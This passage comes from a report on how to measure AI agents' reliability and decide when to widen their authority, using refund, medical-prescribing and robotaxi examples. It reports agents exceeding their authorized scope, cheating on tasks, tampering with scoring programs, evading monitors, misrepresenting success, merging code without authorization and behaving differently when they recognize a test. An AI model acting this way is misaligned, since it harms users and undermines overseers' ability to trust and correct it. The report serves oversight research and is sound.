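The agents could ask questions of a simulated user, played by another model, who approved proposals within scope and refused the rest. Agents exceeded their scope in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted this user before completing the task, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The odds of exceeding scope were still 40% lower in the runs with consultation after adjusting for model, harness, effort and domain.

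Agents overstepped less when they asked, but this is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly on tasks where the limit was easy to see, and overstepped less on those tasks for the same reason. The simulated user also never got tired or approved something carelessly. Zhang and colleagues say studies with real users should come before anyone treats the difference as an effect of asking.

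The timing of the questions is another reason for caution. In 313 of the runs that went out of scope, the agent asked the user a question. In 214 of these, every question came after the first breach. In the other 99, the agent asked something beforehand and overstepped anyway. Counting only the early questions would also make the comparison unfair, because an agent that exceeds its scope on its second step has had little time to ask. A proper test would randomly assign some agents to ask before certain actions and compare them with the rest.

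#### What the 19.2% means

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorized. That holds only if the user's tasks resemble the benchmark's, which were modelled on cases where agents had already overstepped and had pressure built into them. In ordinary work the rate could be much lower. But the count includes only the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so it misses any breach that nobody anticipated. The tasks were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, and a longer job gives an agent more chances to overstep. The figure is best used to compare agents and conditions, and writing it into a policy as the expected rate would be a mistake.

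### Cheating on tasks

The broadest recent source on differences between newer models is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released six days before Neon, in 18.6%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

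Cheating and exceeding one's authority overlap, but they aren't the same. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using, which would count as both. An agent that tampers with the program scoring its work has cheated, but it may not have touched anything outside its permissions. The refund agent that refunds the kettle as well as the lamp has exceeded its scope without cheating. The two measures can diverge widely, as they do for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose result on AuthorizationBench was close to the average of the four models. The shop could use Gray Swan's results to rule out a model, but it can't take 0.8% as the rate at which Astra would exceed its authority on refunds.

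### Whether a measured rate carries over

Even a rate measured on the shop's own refunds can go out of date when the mix of requests changes, though the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent errs on 0.2% of simple returns and 6% of partial returns. If partial returns make up 5% of requests, the overall rate is about 0.5%. If they rise to 20% after Christmas, the overall rate rises to about 1.4%. A shop that knows the rate for each class can recalculate the overall rate from the new mix instead of measuring again.

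Tools and instructions also matter. On the same AuthorizationBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9% in the third. A measured rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness, tools and instructions. To compare two combinations, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends running the same tasks repeatedly in both and comparing the number of successes on each task, which can reveal a change that the overall average doesn't show. The number of runs needed depends on how rare the errors are.

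A new model version may exceed its authority more or less often than the previous one, and different tests may give opposite results. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks go beyond their authorized target. Its announcement of the newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite order. When asked to complete simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol.

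### When the agent recognizes the test

One possible reason for such disagreements is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task, such as how its work will be graded. In another OpenAI test, evaluators planted a forbidden shortcut to the answer, and Astra never tried to use it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

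OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, published in November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), adds that the earlier model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so in its reasoning. If that is right, counting the runs in which a model mentions a test will understate how often it recognizes one.

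If an agent can recognize tests, its measured breach rate could be far below its true rate. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and recognizes a share a of test runs, regardless of their difficulty. If the measured breach rate is m, the rate in the unrecognized runs is m / (1 − a). A measured 1% then means a true rate of 2% if the agent recognizes half the tests, and 10% if it recognizes nine in ten. If it recognizes all of them, the measured rate is zero whatever the true rate is. Assuming perfect behaviour in recognized tests gives the worst case, since a model can notice a test and behave no differently, but nobody can tell from the measured rate alone which case applies.

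The shop can avoid much of this problem by checking a random sample of real refunds after the fact, because those episodes are not staged. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* takes this approach with 8,600 real coding sessions. It reports severe cases of evading a monitor and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. Some of the agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization. These rates still depend on reviewers spotting each case, but the total number of sessions is known. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. It is useful for deciding what to test for, but it can't provide a rate because it doesn't count the episodes in which nothing went wrong.

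## How much evidence should an agent need before its authority is widened?

Suppose a clerk at the shop reviews every refund the agent proposes and approves the first 100 without finding an error. The manager now wants to let the agent pay refunds on its own. The record is encouraging, but an agent that gets one refund in 50 wrong would still have a 13% chance of getting 100 in a row right.

### What a clean record shows

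If each payout is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n correct payouts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An agent with an error rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The true rate may be far below 3/n, but we can't establish that from the record alone.

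If the clerk finds one error, the calculation uses the chance of at most one error, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 4.7/n.

| Payouts checked | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.95% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

A single error therefore raises the limit by more than half. If one occurred in the first 100 payouts, the shop would need nearly 60 more payouts without an error to bring the limit back to 3%.

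Requiring a perfect record can also exclude good agents. To show an error rate below 0.5%, the shop needs 600 payouts without an error. A very good agent, with a true error rate of 0.1%, has only a 55% chance of passing that test. A test of 2,100 payouts that allows up to five errors gives the same protection against a bad agent, and the good one passes it 98% of the time. At $2 a review, the longer test costs $4,200 instead of $1,200.

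The shop also has to fix the length of the test in advance. If it restarts the count after each error and promotes the agent whenever it reaches 600 correct payouts in a row, even an agent with a 0.5% error rate will eventually be promoted, after an average of about 3,850 payouts, or 11 weeks at 50 a day.

### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah suspends selected licensing rules so that companies can try out AI under its supervision. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot there in which an AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only among preapproved treatments and handles neither oral drugs nor severe acne. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions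 itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample.

Accounts of the later reviews differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports reviews at least weekly and then a monthly 10% sample, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. To move up a stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

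By the rule of three, if 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 3%. For 500 patients, it is 0.6%. Either rate would be alarming for a low-risk treatment such as an acne cream. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the system would have a 90% chance of getting through 100 patients without an event and a 61% chance of getting through 500. The condition would therefore stop few systems other than very dangerous ones. In the first stage, the event rate also reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physicians, since the physicians can stop a bad prescription before it does harm.

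The agreement target is easier to miss, but 100 patients are too few to measure agreement precisely. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. Nolla reports an agreement rate of more than 96% in earlier real-world cases. A system with a true rate of 96% would still fall short of 95 in 100 about one time in five.

Patients also differ. If one patient in twenty has a skin condition that resembles acne, the first 100 patients include about five of them. Five correct decisions leave an upper limit of 45% on the error rate for that group, and 25 correct decisions, from about 500 patients, lower it to 11%. The third stage is better at detecting a general decline than at catching single mistakes. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% of them were wrong, a 10% sample would contain at least one wrong prescription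 in 63% of months, but would miss nine out of ten wrong prescriptions overall.

#### The renewal pilot

Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and has published results. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) calls for physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients before they are issued, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. If the reviews found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after 1,250. But 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug, so an error that affects only one drug could easily be missed. The document includes agreement with physicians among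 its benchmarks but sets no pass mark for it.

Doctronic's application relied on a comparison of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The pilot gave the AI a different task, renewing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first. The two agreement rates measure different things, but the gap between them is a reason to test an agent on the work it will do.

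A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two had found the renewal appropriate. This procedure biases the figure upward, because a second opinion sought only after an objection can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Nolla's first stage is better designed because two physicians independently review every prescription.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The comparison is sensible, but the reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a side effect, both reviewers could approve the same bad renewal. They were also Doctronic's own physicians. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack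 of a plan for independent evaluation, which the state has since started.

Reviewers' mistakes can hide a large change in the AI's error rate. Suppose physicians miss 30% of the AI's errors and object to 5% of its good prescriptions. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, they will object to about 5.7% of all prescriptions (0.7% that are wrong and 4.95% that are good). If it is wrong 3% of the time, they will object to about 7.0%. Tripling the error rate therefore adds only about one objection per 100 prescriptions. A clean record is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss errors. If they catch only 70% of them, finding none in 100 cases gives an upper limit of 4.3% on the AI's error rate instead of 3%.

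In April 2026, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. The state also kept the power to change or cancel the pilot. Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase. That phase is easier to defend than the decision to leave it, because prior approval protects patients even while there is too little data to show much.

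### Authority by road type

The driverless-taxi company Waymo has far more data. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough that a comparison over that many miles is meaningful.

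Deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. This figure again follows from the rule of three. Waymo's total mileage would only just have met that standard even if it had included no deaths.

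On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Both decisions are consistent with the 82% figure. Cars can have an excellent average record and still handle a freeway closure badly, just as the refund agent can be good at simple returns and poor at partial ones. California acted on a few events without waiting for a measurable rise in injuries. The state could withdraw the freeway permission separately, without stopping the whole service. The shop could likewise grant separate permissions for simple returns, partial returns and goodwill payments.

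### Failures too rare to test for

Civil aviation rules expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can establish such a rate by testing. By the rule of three, showing it with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need 34 years, and one failure would add another 20.

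Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an observer who has no idea of the failure rate and so treats every rate as equally likely beforehand. After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next n are also free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. An agent that has issued a thousand correct refunds would thus have about an even chance of issuing another thousand without error. An observer with good reason to expect a low failure rate can be more optimistic, but that confidence comes mostly from the earlier reason rather than from the trials.

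Whether this matters for an agent depends on what it can do. Suppose the refund agent could also delete the order database, at a cost of $4 million. To keep the expected loss from deletions to $2 per request, the same as for errors in the payout call, the chance of a deletion on each request would have to be at most one in two million. The shop would need six million requests without a deletion to show this, which would take more than 300 years at 50 a day.

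One answer is to rely on how the system is built. If the agent has no tool that can delete the database, the shop doesn't need to estimate how often it would try. Utah similarly keeps controlled drugs out of the renewal pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but that hard stops prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances.

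Another reply is to add a checker as a safeguard. If an agent and a checker each fail once in 1,000 requests, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same request once in a million. Butler and Finelli objected that independence is an assumption. Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that two programs fail independently takes as much testing as showing the low combined failure rate directly. The objection applies strongly to an agent and a permission checker built on similar language models.

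In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a partial way around this for systems with a safeguard simple enough that it may contain no faults. The chance that the main system and the safeguard both fail on a given request is at most the main system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the safeguard has any fault. If the agent attempts a payout above the cap in one request in 200, and there is one chance in 100 that the code for the cap is faulty, the chance that an excessive payout goes through on a given request is at most one in 20,000. Someone still has to defend the figure of one in 100. Inspection and proof can support it for a few lines of code that compare two numbers, but not for a language model.

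Testers can also concentrate on the difficult cases. If partial returns make up 5% of requests, 600 partial returns handled without error limit the error rate on such returns to 0.5% and their contribution to the overall error rate to 0.025%. The shop would have to review 12,000 requests to see that many in ordinary traffic. This approach works only for difficulties that the testers know about.

### A rule for staged authority

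The shop could combine these ideas in a schedule that it writes before the agent starts work.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Review | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose refunds | Clerk approves each one | At most 5 wrong in 2,100 |
| 2 | Pay refunds up to $100 | Clerk checks each one afterwards | At most 5 wrong in another 2,100 |
| 3 | Pay refunds up to $400 | Clerk checks one in ten, chosen at random | |

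In the second stage, the clerk still approves refunds above $100 in advance, which limits the cost of the agent's mistakes while there is little evidence about its unsupervised work. The shop would run the schedule separately for each class of refund.

Losing authority should take much less evidence than gaining it. Suppose the agent automatically drops back a stage if at least four of the latest 200 checked payouts are wrong. With a true error rate of 0.1%, the chance of four or more errors in any given 200 would be less than one in 10,000. At a rate of 3%, it would be about 85%. A payment to an account outside the shop's records should trigger demotion at once, as the freeway incidents did for Waymo.

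How quickly the shop can demote an agent depends on how many refunds the clerk checks. At 50 refunds a day, a clerk who checks one in ten needs 40 days to check 200. In that time, an agent with a 3% error rate would make about 60 wrong refunds, costing $24,000. Checking every refund would take four days to reach 200, with about six wrong, but would cost $100 a day instead of $10. The shop could check every refund for a while after any change, then return to sampling when the results are stable.

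Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a similar rule, called an error budget, that engineers use to run online services. A service with a target of 99.9% availability may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the team has used up this allowance, it stops releasing new features until the service is back within its target. Under a similar rule, the shop would withdraw the agent's autonomy once the agent's errors had used up their allowance.

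A running trust score, of the kind Shi and colleagues propose, could also be used to promote and demote agents, but a single number doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with one error in 100 payouts and an agent with 100 errors in 10,000 both score 99%, yet the upper limit on the error rate is 4.7% for the first and about 1.2% for the second. A score that controls permissions should therefore use the upper limit, so that a new agent doesn't gain authority from a short lucky run.

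### What survives a model update

All these counts assume that the agent stays the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had judged 31% of its escalations overly cautious. That might help patients, but the 91% agreement rate would then describe the old system. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a more general warning from the law professor Michelle Mello that once an organisation has adopted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the system faced at the start. The review schedule in Doctronic's agreement is based on the number of patients, and no step restarts the count after an update.

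Some evidence carries over to the new model. The $400 limit holds for any model, provided nobody has changed the enforcement point. The shop can also run its reviewed refund cases through the new model in a test copy of its systems and compare the model's decisions with the correct answers. This can reveal a serious decline within hours, but it can't replace live supervision, because the customers in saved cases can't reply to the new model's questions and the developer may have tuned the model on the same cases.

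After an update, the shop could rerun its saved cases and, if the results are at least as good, move the agent back one stage instead of starting again. At 50 refunds a day, 2,100 payouts would still take six weeks, so if the provider replaces the model every three months, the agent will spend nearly half its time regaining authority it had before the update.

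## Should an agent's confidence decide whether it may act?

A staged schedule gives every refund in a class the same review. The clerk would spend less time checking correct refunds if the shop could tell which ones were likely to be wrong and send only those for review. To do that, the shop needs an estimate of each refund's chance of error and a rule for using it.

### When a review pays for itself

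Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action runs, h the cost of a review and m the reviewer's miss rate. Running the action unreviewed costs pL on average. With a review, the shop pays h, and the reviewer still lets through a share m of the wrong actions, so the expected cost is h + pmL. The review is cheaper when

pL(1 − m) > h

Suppose the clerk misses one wrong refund in five, though real reviewers may miss more. With a loss of $400 and a review cost of $2, the threshold for p is 2 / (400 × 0.8), or 0.625%. If only errors in the payout call lose money, p is 0.5%. A review would then save $1.60 on average and cost $2, so a typical refund should run without one. If the shop raised its cap to allow a $4,000 refund, the threshold for that refund would be 0.0625%, and the clerk should review it even though the agent is no less reliable.

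The estimate of p has to include every error that can make the payout wrong. If an error in any of the 20 calls can do that, p is about 9.5%, and a review is worth its cost even on a $60 refund.

When a reviewer misses many errors, a check is worth paying for only if p, the probability that the action is wrong, is higher. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones, so 100 checks stopped only seven bad plans. With that miss rate, a $2 check on a $400 refund would pay only if p were above 3.2%. Even a check this inaccurate can be worth having if it is cheap enough, since at five cents it would pay if p were above 0.08%.

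If the clerk has time for only a few reviews, the refunds the agent is least sure about are not always the best ones to check. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that the cheapest policy reviews the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each further review saves no more than the one before. Reviewing a $4,000 refund with a 0.5% chance of error saves an expected $14 after the cost of the review, while reviewing a $60 refund with a 5% chance of error saves 40 cents. These figures assume that m, the clerk's chance of missing an error, is constant, but a forged delivery record that misleads the agent may well mislead the clerk too.

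### How exact the estimate must be

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for a perfect reviewer and prove that any constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost. At the shop, where the reviewer is imperfect, the agent should escalate a $400 refund when its confidence is below 99.375%. If it overstates its confidence by one percentage point, refunds will go through without review until the true chance of error reaches 1.625%. At a 1.6% chance of error, an unreviewed refund costs $6.40 on average and a reviewed one $3.28. An agent that reports its confidence in whole percentages can't apply the 99.375% threshold precisely, because it will escalate every refund it rates at 99% and none it rates at 100%.

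Leaving the whole decision to the agent adds another source of error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models prediction tasks based on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals. They told each model how accurate a simple predictor was on cases of that kind, then asked it whether to act or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 90% for four others, and larger models were not consistently more or less cautious.

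Telling models how much worse an error was than an escalation helped some of them. When an error was four times as bad, GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected loss 64.7% of the time with minimal reasoning and no stated ratio, and 87.1% with more reasoning and the ratio stated. A small model that the researchers trained to calculate the expected loss chose correctly almost every time, but without the accuracy figure it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary code at the enforcement point can easily do the calculation, but finding p is difficult.

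### Cisco's task-based model

Some designs put risk and uncertainty into the authorization decision without estimating p. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, propose one for tasks that no existing policy covers. Their model, developed at the networking company Cisco, works as follows:

1. The agent submits its goal in ordinary language.
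2. A language model acting as a judge receives the goal, some fixed security principles and a list of tools with preassigned risk scores.
3. The judge writes a temporary policy with the permissions that the task needs. It also produces a risk score for the task, such as the highest score of any tool in the policy, and an uncertainty score from 0 to 1 for its own plan.
4. If either score exceeds its threshold, a security officer reviews the request. Otherwise, the system issues a short-lived token containing the permissions, and enforcement points check the agent's calls against it.

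In the main example, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database, copy its outgoing traffic to a sandbox and restore a replacement from backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 out of 10 and restoring the backup has 7.0, so the task takes the higher score, 9.5. The judge's uncertainty is 0.75. Both scores exceed their thresholds, 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty, so the request goes to an analyst. The analyst approves it, and the agent receives a token that lasts about ten minutes. A second agent, which counts new sales leads and posts the total to a chat channel, scores 3.0 for risk and 0.10 for uncertainty and gets its token automatically.

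The firewall change would need approval however certain the judge was, which is a sensible safeguard against an overconfident model. But two separate thresholds don't account for how risk and uncertainty combine. A task with a risk score of 7.9 and an uncertainty score of 0.59 would run, while a sales report with scores of 3.0 and 0.61 would wait for an analyst, though the first probably has the higher expected loss. Risk is also scored per tool, so a $6 refund and a $400 refund would get the same score.

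The uncertainty score measures how unsure the judge is about its policy, not what the agent will do under it. A judge could be quite certain that a refund task needs the refund tool, and the agent could still refund the kettle that the customer kept. Fleming and colleagues ran no experiment, and they left calibrating the score and defending against attackers who manipulate it to future work.

### The trust-to-risk ratio

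Shi and colleagues propose dividing a trust score by a risk score. The trust score multiplies five factors: the reliability of the agent's sources, the model's certainty, the consistency of its reasoning across repeated attempts, the trustworthiness of the tool and the safety of what the tool returns. The risk score is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far the damage could spread. The system runs the action if the ratio is above an upper threshold, refuses it if the ratio is below a lower threshold, and asks the user if the ratio is in between.

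One of Shi and colleagues' two worked cases draws on reports from December 2025 about a phone agent that was buying tickets for its user. The agent tapped the screen so fast that other companies' fraud controls flagged it as a bot and froze the user's accounts. Shi and colleagues assign this tapping pattern a trust factor of 0.2, which gives a ratio of (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.2. The system blocks the tapping because this ratio is below their threshold of 1.2.

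That result looks right, but the same threshold would stop the agent from buying tickets on its own at any speed. If the agent tapped like a human, the 0.2 would become 1.0 and the ratio would be 1.0. Even perfect trust in every factor would give only 1.11. Shi and colleagues chose all these numbers by hand and did not test the ratio on running agents.

The scores in both proposals have no natural unit. Nobody can observe whether an agent's trust was really 0.9 or an action's risk was really 9.5. If a company doubled all its risk scores, the actions would be no more dangerous, but every trust-to-risk ratio would halve, so someone has to choose thresholds to suit the scale. In the rule pL(1 − m) > h, L and h are in dollars and p is a frequency that can be checked against reviewed cases, so the threshold follows from the costs.

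### Where a confidence number comes from

The simplest way to estimate p is to ask the agent for its confidence alongside each tool call. Another is to run the same decision several times and measure how often the runs agree. If four runs propose a $60 refund and one proposes $90, the agreement is 80%. This can reveal random variation, but not a misreading that recurs in every run.

Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict whether coding attempts would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those.

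A third method trains a separate model to estimate whether the first model's answer is correct. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, then sets the escalation threshold on a separate set of labelled cases, using the costs of errors and reviews. For the shop, the clerk's past reviews could supply the labels.

Whatever its source, the number can be used as p only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the refunds with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong. To check this, the shop can sort past refunds into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share that were right. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band, is the expected calibration error. Skipping this check can make escalation useless. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026), a controller's raw preference for its chosen option,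 when treated as a chance of success, made nearly every episode look doubtful, including the successful ones.

An agent's confidence scores can be calibrated without helping a clerk choose which refunds to review. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time and reports 99.5% confidence for every refund is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are all the same. The scores must also discriminate, meaning that successes tend to score higher than failures. The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 50% for guessing.

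*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs recalibration before it can serve as a probability. Recalibration replaces each score with the success rate of past cases that had similar scores. This corrects scores that are consistently too high or too low, but it can't improve a poor ranking.

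The shop would have to check calibration separately for each class of refund. In their tests, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The estimate averaged 80%, against a true 78%, but on particular groups of cases it was up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high. The shop would also have to review about 480 refunds in the top band, and find no errors, to show with 95% confidence that refunds in that band are wrong less than 0.625% of the time.

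### Overconfidence in tests

Kaddour and colleagues tested three leading models of the time on 100 difficult software tasks. After each attempt, a fresh copy of the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Average estimate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
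| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

Estimates made before the attempt distinguished success from failure slightly better for all three models, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that inspecting a plausible-looking solution makes a model more confident.

Telling the inspecting model to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. For GPT, though, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad attempts. Simple recalibration reduced the error to 0.01, but because the estimates distinguished so weakly between good and bad attempts, most of the recalibrated ones would lie close to the average success rate of 35% and be of little help in choosing what to review.

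Barkan, Black and Sourbut (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, 2025) also found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could complete. They offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and each model could complete about half of them. The models chose fairly rationally given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After some failures, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer and earned more, but became only slightly better at recognizing which contracts they could complete.

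Confidence during a long task is also a poor warning of failure. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through their tasks had an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. They also show that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't give calibrated confidence in the whole run. As with error rates per call, the chance that a whole run succeeds depends on how the errors cluster.

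Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the outcome of its attempt. The calibration part of the reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is 70%, the model gets the highest average reward by stating 70%. In a simulated household, this training and a small adjustment that discouraged extreme scores cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12.

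The trained model could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A refund agent with this ability could flag partial returns as difficult, but so could a fixed rule, and the agent might not detect when it was getting a particular return wrong.

Most of these models are older than current ones, and the tasks were much harder than refunds. An agent that gets 99.5% of refunds right cannot overestimate its average success rate by 40 points. But the shop's threshold is so close to 100% that even a half-point error would matter, and none of these studies shows that an agent's confidence is that accurate.

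### Acting within an error budget

KnowNo, a 2023 robot planning system, introduced calibrated asking. As Samani and Atkeson describe it, a language model proposes several next actions and scores each one. The designers use past instructions with known correct actions to set a score threshold, so that the actions above it include the correct one with a chosen probability. This probability holds if new instructions resemble the past ones. If only one action is above the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose. If a customer who bought two lamps writes "refund the broken one", a refund agent built this way would probably find two candidates above the threshold and ask which lamp.

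*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to three models that debate multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. The user sets a budget, which limits the share of all questions on which the system acts on a wrong answer. After each round, the system summarizes the debate in two numbers, the support for the leading answer and its lead over the next one. It looks up groups of 128, 256 and 512 past debates with similar numbers and calculates how often the leading answer was right in each group. From each rate, it subtracts one allowance for luck in the sample and another for differences between the past debates and the new one. If the best of the three results is high enough, the system acts. If no round produces such a result, it defers the question to a person.

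In the main test, the researchers used training data to choose a budget for each of six datasets. They also tried the same fixed budgets on all six.

| Dataset | Error if it always answers | Chosen budget | Questions acted on | Wrong actions, share of all questions | Acted on, fixed 15% budget | Acted on, fixed 30% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 3.0% | 74.9% | 84.0% |
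| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 2.3% | none | 97.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 4.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 9.4% | none | none |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 3.2% | none | 22.2% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 2.7% | none | none |

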